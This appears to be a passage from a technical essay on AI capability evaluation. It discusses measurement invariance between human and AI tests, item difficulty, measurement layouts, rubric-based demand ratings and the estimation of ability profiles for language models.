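*AGC-Bench* (2026), which reports a general creativity factor across 83 models, tested whether this result depended on the choice of models by repeating the analysis on 500 random selections of 60 models. The factor remained stable, so a few unusual models did not create it. But each random selection has roughly the same mix of weak and strong models as the full set, so the test can't show what would happen with a different mix. A better test would compare models of similar overall strength. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* comes a little closer to this by removing the effect of models' steady improvement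 over time. All the correlations between its benchmarks stayed positive, so that improvement does not fully explain them.

### What the correlations can rule out

These findings weaken Freiesleben's case for defining abilities through networks. He expects reasoning to be related to some abilities and independent of others, but most capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Desai and colleagues found no reliable difference between reasoning and knowledge that would stop someone from swapping the labels. Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmarks first when results conflict with the network. That is sensible while so many benchmarks have obvious flaws, but if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no result could count against the theory.

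Networks of expected correlations are more convincing as evidence that a test does not measure the ability it names than as evidence that it does. BBQ's accuracy score does not follow the same pattern as the other measures of bias, and one can see this without a theory of how models work internally. Freiesleben claims only that if real causes lie behind the scores, they should produce the expected correlations. Missing correlations therefore count against a test's name, but a test that has them may still measure model size, answer format or general strength.

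Researchers also need experiments to support the claim that a test measures reasoning. They can alter the items while keeping the required reasoning the same, as in the experiments with reworded puzzles, or change the answer format and check whether the ranking of models stays the same. They can also train a model in a way that should improve its reasoning but not its knowledge. If its scores then rise on reasoning tests in several formats but stay level on knowledge tests, that would be good evidence that the tests measure different things, even if the two sets of scores correlate strongly across the models on a leaderboard.

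## Do tests made for people measure the same ability in an AI system?

The same question can measure different things in people and AI systems. Suppose a logic puzzle and its solution appear on a few dozen websites. Hardly anyone who takes the test has seen those pages, so the people who solve the puzzle are mostly the better reasoners. But some language models had the pages in their training data and others didn't. The puzzle may therefore separate models that have memorised the solution from those that haven't, so a right answer from a model isn't good evidence of reasoning.

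### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates scores to the construct in the same way in different populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's level on the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. If the construct is reasoning, for example, each score should be equally common among people and models with the same level of reasoning. The two groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from reasoning.

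The simplest way to see how this fails is to assume that scores rise in a straight line with ability:

X = α + λ · ξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score at an ability of zero, the loading λ is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and ε is noise. Suppose α is 40 and λ is 10 for people. For models, α is 70 because they have memorised many of the answers, and λ is only 2 because reasoning makes little difference to the rest.

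| Reasoning ability | Person's expected score | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 74 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 |

When the model and the person both have a reasoning ability of 2, the model scores 14 points higher, but when both have an ability of 5, it scores 10 points lower. If the loadings matched and only the intercepts differed, a ten-point difference within either group would reflect the same difference in reasoning, but a model's score still couldn't be compared with a person's.

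Invariance can also fail among people, which is why nobody gives a university entrance exam to young children. It can fail among models too. MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so further training on legal texts can raise a model's average considerably. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that this training increased the model's general intelligence.

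### What human tests leave out

Questions that nearly everyone answers correctly don't help tell people apart, so tests for adults contain few of them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that ordinary IQ tests therefore omit some important elements of intelligence that almost all people share. For example, IQ tests for healthy adults don't check whether they know that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. Some of the omitted elements do appear in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals.

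Employers make similar assumptions. Hernández-Orallo notes that a test for lorry drivers doesn't check whether the applicant can understand an order from the boss. Such assumptions are risky with a machine. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 did very well on general knowledge but scored zero on storing new information long term. A person with that much knowledge would almost certainly remember next week what a colleague said today.

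This omission would matter even if a test had perfect measurement invariance. A model and a person could have the same level of reasoning, and the test could measure it accurately in both, but the person would still be the safer choice for a job that also requires the things the test left out.

### The case for human tests

After IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Detterman's *A challenge to Watson* (2011) proposed giving computers a real IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the lower level, programmers could give the computer data and then write algorithms to organise it. At the higher level, they had to provide every algorithm before supplying any data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman held that only a computer that passed the higher level could be called truly intelligent.

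This was a better challenge than another quiz, because one computer would have to take a whole set of new tests. The higher level was also meant to credit the machine rather than its programmers. Current language models arguably come closer to that level than Watson did, because they organise information through training, although developers can choose the training data with tests in mind.

In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", which would use intelligence tests to guide research as well as measure its results. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Allen Newell.

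Human tests also let readers compare a model's score with people's scores. If a model scores 62% on a new benchmark, readers can't tell whether that is impressive. On an established exam, thousands of people's results show how unusual the score is, and there may be decades of research on what it predicts. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that cognitive ability helps to predict students' grades. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's results on university entrance and professional exams with the distribution of human scores.

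Dowe and Hernández-Orallo rejected Detterman's proposal because a test that works well for people may not work outside the population that psychologists designed it for. They still agreed that some human IQ tests were much better than any test AI researchers had developed by then.

### The case against

Sanghi and Dowe's small program had already come close to an average IQ score on tests it had not seen. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were sure Detterman's experts could write tests that it would fail. But programmers would then improve the program, the experts would write new tests, and so on. The tests would come to resemble CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. CAPTCHAs distinguish people from current machines, but nobody thinks reading distorted letters is a good measure of intelligence.

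Their deeper objection is that psychologists' methods need a population. Psychologists consider an item hard if few people solve it, and a good measure of general intelligence if the people who solve it also do well on other tests. Machines have no natural population from which to calculate either figure. Someone could write a program that fails every easy item and solves every hard one. The figures for people don't carry over to machines either. Among people, arithmetic is only weakly related to general intelligence while completing a series is strongly related to it, yet simple programs can do both. Reading distorted text probably has little to do with intelligence in people, but it was hard for machines at the time.

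Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD gives six reasons not to use human tests on AI systems. One is that psychologists design the tests for a particular population, and the tests lack measurement invariance beyond it. Another is that AI systems have abilities that people don't, which the tests are unlikely to cover.

Two other reasons concern the test-taker. First, a person is an agent with a body, whereas an AI system may be only a component, such as a program that labels images. Second, one person can do well on many tests, but the claim that "AI" had passed two tests often meant that two different systems had passed one each. The second reason has become much weaker since 2021, because a single language model can now take hundreds of different tests.

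A test may also fail to measure the same ability in an AI system because of how the system gets its score. Developers can build a system for one test, using specialised knowledge or carefully selected training data. People and machines also use very different amounts of data and computation, and a machine's score may depend on unacknowledged human work, such as labelling the data. These differences matter less to someone who only wants to know what a finished system can do, but anyone who treats the score as a measure of an ability needs to consider measurement invariance, which is whether the test measures the same thing in both groups.

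Sühr and colleagues also doubt that human constructs apply to machines at all. They compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to develop new tests for constructs that suit AI, but they admit it is unclear which population to calibrate these tests on, since so many models derive from a few originals and new models may soon differ from all of them. Tests made for AI could therefore lack measurement invariance too.

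### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Researchers can partly check this by comparing which questions people and models get wrong. If every question were easier for models by the same amount, their results would look like those of more able people. But if models do well on questions that people find hard and badly on questions that people find easy, the same total score means different things for the two groups.

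*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 549 reading, history and economics questions from a national assessment of American pupils and 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. For each question, it compared the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer with the share of human test-takers who got it right. The two agreed best on one level of the Cambridge exams, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Agreement was mostly weaker elsewhere, and larger models didn't clearly match people more closely. In a second analysis, some models were significantly more confident on the history questions that nine- and ten-year-olds found harder.

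A correlation of 0.4 is not as low as it seems, because it compares one model with the average of many people. Suppose that 60% of people answer a typical question correctly, and that this share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. An average person's right and wrong answers would then have a correlation of only about 0.41 with those shares, since a single person's results are partly luck. The models' best results are therefore roughly what one might expect from a person, but the negative correlations are harder to explain this way.

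Comparing a group of models with a group of people avoids most of this problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using over 20 models, including GPT-5, and 4,183 questions from medical licensing exams, Cambridge reading tests and the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They first showed the models each question with its answer and asked how hard it would be for students. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual difficulty for students, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. They then estimated how hard each question was for the models, based on which models answered it correctly. These estimates matched the difficulty for students even less well than the predictions did.

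A weak correlation between how hard questions are for people and for models may partly mean that the exams were too easy for the models, which often answered the hard questions easily. When almost every model answers correctly, the results can't show which questions are harder for models. Comparing people and models on questions that about half of each group can answer would be more convincing.

Other studies use human ratings or similar measures of difficulty instead of test results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds little or no positive correlation between these measures and difficulty for models on most datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it finds mostly no correlation or a negative one. The agreement is stronger in competition mathematics, where *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between the rated difficulty of problems and models'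 accuracy, meaning that models tend to do worse on problems that people consider harder. What makes a question hard may therefore be more similar for people and models in mathematics than in subjects that depend on recalling facts.

Even if the same items are hard for both people and AI systems, the test may not measure the same ability in both. If easy puzzles appear on more websites than hard ones, models that rely on memory will also do better on the easy ones. When the pattern of difficulty differs between groups, psychologists look for the items that favour one group and revise them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes this practice, which could make some human tests fairer to AI systems. Evaluators can also train every model on the same practice questions before the test, which would be impractical with people, so that differences in preparation matter less.

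### Do the scores have the same structure?

Researchers can also ask whether the scores of people and models form the same factors. Much of this work uses personality questionnaires, which don't measure abilities but show how a test can fail. Suppose a questionnaire has a scale from 1 to 5, and a model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second item is scored in reverse, so its 4 counts as a 2 and the model's average is 3. Human averages on one standard questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that agrees with everything appears to have a normal human personality.

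*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this tendency in three language models. Their answers didn't form the five factors found in people, even where a standard measure of internal consistency looked acceptable. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the factors in models' answers often reflect only whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers the score. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately consistent but did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite behavior.

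A tendency to agree wouldn't help a model solve logic puzzles, so these failures are weak evidence about ability tests. The evidence on abilities is more limited. Ilić and Gignac found that human ability categories didn't fit language models, but they used scores on AI benchmarks, not a validated set of human tests.

### Placing a system among adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose keeping the comparison with people but replacing the tests. They would give AI systems and a large sample of adults new, unpublished tasks for each of their ten faculties, under the same conditions. The sample would match the population's demographics but include only people with at least an upper secondary education. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. For each faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

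A system below the median on any faculty would have a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, which would match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer this standard to requiring the system to beat the best person, because the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is hard to estimate.

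The proposal addresses several objections to human tests. Unpublished tasks make it much harder for a system to memorise answers, although developers can still train it on similar tasks. The same system has to take every test, so nobody can combine the successes of different systems. Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, which would cover some of what IQ tests leave out.

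New tasks don't guarantee measurement invariance, though. A person and a model might both solve an unpublished planning problem, one by planning and the other by adapting a familiar solution. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tasks may not isolate the intended faculty, and want evaluators to report the resulting uncertainty. But their three-stage protocol doesn't include a check that the tasks measure the same ability in people and models.

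A percentile also depends on how much people's scores vary, as Hernández-Orallo warned in the OECD chapter. Suppose people average 90 points on a memory task, with a standard deviation of 2, and 50 points on a reasoning task, with a standard deviation of 20. A system scores four points below the human average on both. If the human scores follow a bell curve, the system is at the 2nd percentile for memory but the 42nd for reasoning, because people's scores vary much less on the memory task.

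Percentile rankings cause the most trouble for abilities that nearly all adults share. If 95% of people get full marks on a task, a system with full marks outperforms only 5% of them, which puts it below the median even though it made no mistakes. Evaluators could count each tie as half a win, but that would only raise the system to about the 52nd percentile, and it could never reach the 99th. They could also make the task harder until people's scores spread out, but the task might then measure something other than the basic ability.

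A system's percentile also depends on which people are sampled. Suppose the education requirement excludes a quarter of adults, and a system outperforms 60% of those who remain. If it would also outperform 90% of those excluded, its percentile among all adults would be 67.5. People's abilities can also change over time. Hernández-Orallo suggests that factual memory is declining because people can look things up online, which would raise the percentile of a system that hadn't improved.

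Hernández-Orallo prefers scales that don't depend on any population and would use percentiles only as a last resort. He still considers percentiles better than the common practice of calling a system "human-level" once it reaches the human average.

### Scales without a reference population

On such a scale, a system's level depends on the difficulty of the items it can solve, and evaluators determine that difficulty without counting how many people solve them. The level stays the same no matter who else takes the test, just as the height of a jump doesn't depend on who else competes. The scale can also separate two systems that both outperform everyone in the human sample, which percentiles cannot do.

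The C-test was an early attempt to calculate the difficulty of test items mathematically, using letter series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommended this approach in their reply to Detterman, but they reported that Sanghi and Dowe's program could score slightly better than people on the C-test. Calculating difficulty removes the need to estimate it from a population of test-takers, but it doesn't ensure that people and machines use the same ability to solve the items.

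Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a machine that evaluators know nothing about needs a "universal" test, one valid for people, animals and any kind of machine. Such a test can't assume that the test-taker understands language or has any particular sense, so they expected it to be less precise and less efficient than a test made for one species. In early trials, some simple algorithms outscored people on varied, randomly generated tasks, a problem similar to the C-test's.

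A level on a calculated scale means little to most readers until they know how people do on it. Even the C-test's designers used human judgement to choose its range of difficulties, from 7 to 14, because easier items looked trivial to them and harder ones were a real challenge. Evaluators could give items of known difficulty to a sample of adults, then report both the system's level and the share of adults who reach it. They could do the same with scales that rate how much of each ability an item demands. If people or the system often failed items rated as easy and solved items rated as hard, that would suggest the scale doesn't describe what makes the items difficult for them.

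## Can ability levels be estimated from task results and predict new ones?

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. An evaluator who calls a system fit for a job expects it to do well on work that was not in the test, just as a university expects entrance exams to predict how applicants will do in their degrees. An ability level should allow such predictions in more cases than an average score does, as it did for the high jumper. But the evaluator first has to estimate that level from the system's results.

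### Working backwards from passes and failures

If we know a system's level and an item's demand, the logistic curve gives the probability that the system will pass. An evaluator has the opposite problem, since she knows which items the system passed and wants to find its level. Bayes' rule lets her work backwards:

P(level | results) ∝ P(level) · P(results | level)

An evaluator starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible ability level. She multiplies each probability by the probability that a system at that level would produce the observed results, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

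Suppose a system's planning level is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely at the start. It passes an item with a demand of 2 and fails an item with a demand of 3. With an intercept of zero, a system at level 3 has a 73% chance of passing the easier item and a 50% chance of failing the harder one, so it would produce both results about 37% of the time. The figure is the same for level 2, and 24% for levels 1 and 4. Rescaling these figures to add up to 100% gives levels 2 and 3 a probability of 30% each, and levels 1 and 4 a probability of 20% each. The evaluator therefore learns very little from two results. If the system passed ten items with a demand of 2 and failed ten with a demand of 3, levels 2 and 3 would together have a probability of 99%.

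This calculation assumes the demands of 2 and 3 are already known. An evaluator can determine these values from the results of many test-takers, or by examining the items before anyone tries them.

### Difficulty from the test-takers

Item response theory uses the results themselves to estimate both the test-takers' abilities and the items' difficulties. Its simplest version has one ability θ for each test-taker and one difficulty b for each item:

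P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A computer searches for the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (b) that make the observed answers most probable, without using any description of what the items require. An item that few test-takers pass gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who passes difficult items gets a high ability.

The formula contains only the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and often use the average test-taker's ability. If this year's average model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, the puzzle's difficulty is 0. If next year's average model has an 88% chance, its difficulty falls to −2. Burden and colleagues object that an item's difficulty can change when evaluators add new items, and that a system's ability can change when they add new systems.

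A shift in the scale's zero point between years is fairly easy to correct if the two years' tests share some items, because analysts can use those items to line up the scales. But this doesn't work if different items are hard for the new models. Suppose arithmetic was harder than vocabulary for last year's models but is easier for this year's. No single set of item difficulties would then describe both groups.

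Lexin Zhou and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that most versions of item response theory cannot predict success on an item outside the original pool, because there is no estimate of an item's difficulty until someone has tried it. They mention one exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty from its features.

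### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues also start from an item's features, but estimate the abilities of one system at a time. They use a measurement layout, a diagram with formulas attached that shows how an item's features and a system's properties lead to success or failure. The properties include ability levels, biases such as a preference for turning left, and a noise level for results that nothing else explains. An evaluator works backwards through the layout to estimate these properties from test results, then forwards to predict results on new items.

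They first applied this to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple tasks. The features were the reward's size, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. One agent, Juohmaru, succeeded on 54% of the tasks and did worse as the rewards got smaller and further away. Its estimated navigation level was 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so 69 tasks left a lot of uncertainty. Another agent, sparklemotion, succeeded on 36%, but its failures were not related to the task features, and its estimated navigation level was only 0.40. A low level can mean that an agent reaches only nearby rewards or that it fails unpredictably.

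To test the predictions, the researchers repeatedly held out a random fifth of the tasks. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted the held-out results better than their average scores did. An average score is already a good predictor for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams and ran a second test with simulated agents. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. The other team designed a layout and tried to work out each agent's profile without having seen it. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but were held back by another weakness.

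The second team failed to spot the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simple rule, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. Their successes counted as evidence of the ability in the layout, so estimating levels does not solve the problem of shortcuts. The team also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Their layout did not include task type, and all the other object-permanence tasks involved platforms, so they concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad with platforms.

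The typical error in the object-permanence estimates was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. The method therefore works well when the layout includes the features that matter, but the evaluator needs detailed knowledge of the tasks to find them.

### Rating demands with rubrics

Experts cannot design a new layout for every benchmark. *General Scales* (Zhou and colleagues, first posted in March 2025 and published in final form in *Nature* in April 2026) instead uses a language model to rate each item on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The remaining two are atypicality, or how unusual an item is, and volume. For example, an item that requires ten correct easy additions is harder than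 an item that requires one because it has more volume, not because it needs more quantitative reasoning. A separate measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the answer by chance.

The rubric for each scale describes the ability and then each level from 0 to 5 or above, with three example items per level. For instance, a rater might give a logic puzzle about overlapping categories a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, which means nearly everyone at level 1, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. Zhou and colleagues use the same rule for every scale so that a 3 in logic is comparable to a 3 in chemistry.

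They have not yet calibrated the levels against people's results, and one of their examples doesn't fit the scale. They suggest that the standard false-belief test could be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that one person in a thousand can solve it, but most schoolchildren can.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three of them rating each item and discussing large disagreements. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where random ratings would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. On a six-point scale with two raters, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels. That is fairly close, but each level is supposed to represent a tenfold change in how many people can solve the item.

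### What existing benchmarks demand

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' demands on that ability average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the demands on all other abilities average less than 2. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific. For example, a benchmark based on civil service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its items' demands reach a standard deviation of 1 only for knowledge of the applied and social sciences. Success on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depends mainly on whether a model can find the relevant details in a text.

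The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A benchmark whose items are all at level 3 would fail the sensitivity criterion but could still separate systems just above that level from systems just below it. Zhou and colleagues also had to translate designers' claims, such as "analytical skills", into their own scales. The finding that most benchmarks mix several abilities is better supported than the finding that none passes.

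Demand ratings can also explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad problems) and 13.3% on the harder half. Its estimated levels for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while a typical item from the harder half of OlymMATH demands about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that demand less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but more scientific knowledge. Either the GSM8K score or the 13.3% alone could mislead someone about how well the model reasons.

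### From ratings to ability levels

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and defined a model's level on a scale as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, they fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. They left out items on which any other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. This left 3,785 items for knowledge of the natural sciences. Meta's largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, answered 62% of them correctly and had an estimated level of 4.3. If an evaluator filled the test with copies of the hardest items, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3.

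Leaving out items that place higher demands on other abilities doesn't fully separate the abilities, because the remaining items can place equally high demands on them. If most level-4 science questions also require level-4 logic, a model may fail them because it reasons poorly, and its estimated level for scientific knowledge will be too low. The estimates for the strongest models are also uncertain, because the test has few items at level 5. Half the weight in fitting each curve comes from an assumed success rate of zero at level 20, and the estimated levels above 5 that some models have depend heavily on this assumption.

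A model's level on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as one would expect, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds.

### Predicting unseen items

The researchers then tested whether the demand ratings could predict success on held-out items. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

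Each predictor's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed. A coin toss would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average for every item. When the held-out items came from the same tasks as the training items, the demand ratings scored 0.84, about the same as the trained Llama predictor. When whole tasks were new, the ratings scored 0.81, the Llama predictor 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. When whole benchmarks were new, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other predictors fell much further.

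The probabilities based on demand ratings were also well calibrated. For example, items with a predicted success rate of 70% had an actual rate close to 70%. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training the random forest took seconds, while training the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

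These results are good, but they are better evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability levels, because the random forest doesn't use the 18 levels. It learns directly from a model's results on thousands of rated items, and it can use atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities. Zhou and colleagues say that these three measures account for an important part of the predictability. In the supplement to *General Scales*, they note that one could instead compare a model's levels with an item's demands, as Burden and colleagues did. That would be a more direct test of whether the levels predict new results.

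### Sixteen abilities reduced to eight

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues combined demand ratings with measurement layouts, so their predictions do depend on ability levels. Their study partially checks the earlier work, using different rubrics, items and systems. It is not an independent replication, because three of the five researchers also worked on *General Scales*, and two of those three worked on the original measurement layouts.

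The researchers began with 18 abilities in four groups: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative abilities. They collected items from 22 benchmarks, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash independently rated each item from 0 to 5 on every ability. The two models hardly agreed on which items demanded more of two abilities, prospective memory (remembering to do something later) and attention and inhibitory control. The rank correlations were at most 0.09, so the researchers dropped both. For the other 16 abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers averaged the two sets of ratings and removed items with invalid ratings, which left 19,535 items.

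Many of these abilities were hard to separate because the same items demanded them. If every item that requires a lot of planning also requires a lot of mental simulation, a failure is equally good evidence of a weakness in either. The researchers therefore merged abilities with similar patterns of demand, which reduced the 16 to eight. The merged estimates are more reliable but less specific. A low level for "action planning and simulation", for example, does not show which of the two is weak. The eight groups also depend on the benchmarks used, because the researchers merged abilities that the same items demanded, whether or not the abilities themselves were similar.

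### Language models rating items for language models

Both studies use language models to rate items that test language models, which could be circular. If GPT-4o gives high ratings to items it often gets wrong itself, the ratings might predict other models' failures without describing what the items require.

Prunty and colleagues reply that a rater has a different role from a test-taker. It applies rubrics written by human experts, and earlier research has found that language models apply such rubrics much as people do. But their rater, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the six systems they tested, and GPT-4o, the rater in Zhou and colleagues' earlier study, was one of the 15 models in that study. Zhou and colleagues also repeated their ratings with DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did and gave similar predictions. A much smaller Llama model agreed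 less well and predicted somewhat worse.

The second rater makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that language models share. For example, a model might rate missing-letter questions as very low in demand, which would be correct for people but misleading for models such as GPT-4 that had trouble with them.

Two raters can also agree closely on average without agreeing about which items are harder. If nearly every item is at level 1 or 2, raters who choose between these levels at random will always be within one level of each other. Prunty and colleagues found agreement within one level on at least 74% of items for every ability they kept. The rank correlations are more informative, and some were low. Giving a sample of the items to people would check the ratings without relying on a language model's judgement. Both groups of researchers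 leave this comparison with human results to later work.

### Recovering known profiles

Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated agents. They drew each agent's eight levels at random, simulated its answers to every item, then tried to recover the levels from the answers alone. They did this with several combination rules, adjusting the intercept each time so that the agents got 60% of the items right. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated levels for each ability.

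| Ability | Items that need it | Averaging | Soft minimum, temperature 1 | Soft minimum, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
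| Social cognition | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Averaging did worst on the abilities that almost every item needs. This is because, if every item needs both language and information integration, the formula uses only the sum of the two levels. It therefore cannot determine which is higher, however much the items' demands vary. The compensatory model in Huang and colleagues' planning study has the same limitation. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 are also less impressive than they look, because a method that used only the sum, and estimated each ability as half of it, would achieve a correlation of about 0.71 for two unrelated abilities.

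Varied demands do help under the soft minimum. An item that requires a lot of planning and little language mostly tests planning, because planning is the likely bottleneck. The researchers chose a temperature of 1 because the lowest correlation for any ability was higher at that setting than at any other.

This is a good reason to hope that real items have bottlenecks, but not evidence that they do. Each time, the researchers estimated the levels with the same combination rule that had produced the answers. They acknowledge that this shows only that the method can recover profiles if its assumptions are true. Burden and colleagues' blind test was harder because one team invented agents that didn't always fit the other team's layout. The errors were much larger for the agents that didn't fit. A similar test here would simulate the answers by averaging and then estimate the levels with the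 soft minimum.

### Why the shape was recovered but not the level

An ability profile has an overall level, which is the agent's average across abilities, and a shape, which is how each ability compares with that average. In the simulations, the estimated shapes correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. When each agent had its own intercept, the estimated overall levels correlated at only 0.12 with the true ones.

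This is an identifiability problem, which means that different values of the unknown quantities fit the data equally well. Suppose one agent has ability levels of 4 and 2 and an intercept of −1, and another has levels of 3 and 1 and an intercept of 0. On an item with demands of 2 and 1, the first agent's margins are 2 and 1, and the second agent's are 1 and 0. Under the weakest-link rule:

z = −1 + min(2, 1) = 0

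z = 0 + min(1, 0) = 0

Both agents have a 50% chance of success. Their chances are also equal on every other item, so testing more items wouldn't distinguish them. The same is true under averaging and the soft minimum, because adding 1 to every ability always cancels subtracting 1 from the intercept. But the shape of the profile is unaffected, since both agents are two levels better at one ability than at the other.

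When the data are consistent with many different estimates, the result depends on the prior. Prunty and colleagues assumed that each ability level was probably near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of eight levels should vary by only about 0.28 between agents. They gave the intercept a standard deviation of 5. As a result, differences in overall success between agents appeared almost entirely in their intercepts, and their estimated ability levels stayed close to 3.

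The researchers solved this by giving all agents the same intercept. If one agent then does better than another overall, it must have higher ability levels.

| | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept | True intercept known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation for overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation for ranking agents on work activities | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

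The solution has two drawbacks. It assumes that nothing makes every item harder for one system alone. If a model often loses marks for the format of its answers, the method will give low estimates for all its abilities. It also makes each system's estimate depend at least slightly on the other systems in the study, which measurement layouts were designed to avoid.

Sharing an intercept also determines only the differences between systems. Adding 1 to every ability of every system and subtracting 1 from the shared intercept still changes no prediction, and a correlation would not reveal the shift. The prior therefore determines where the whole group sits on the scale. This shows in the estimates for the six real systems, which average 3.0 across all systems and abilities, the value the researchers assumed at the start. We can say that one system is half a level above another, but a level of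 3 does not by itself mean that a system passes half the items with a demand of 3.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by setting the intercept to zero by convention. Zhou and colleagues do roughly this when they define a level as the demand at which a model succeeds half the time. But a system with a formatting problem would still look less able than it is.

### Profiles of six systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. None of these was among the newest models by October 2026, and most were small or inexpensive versions at release. The models in *General Scales* are older, and the strongest is OpenAI's o1.

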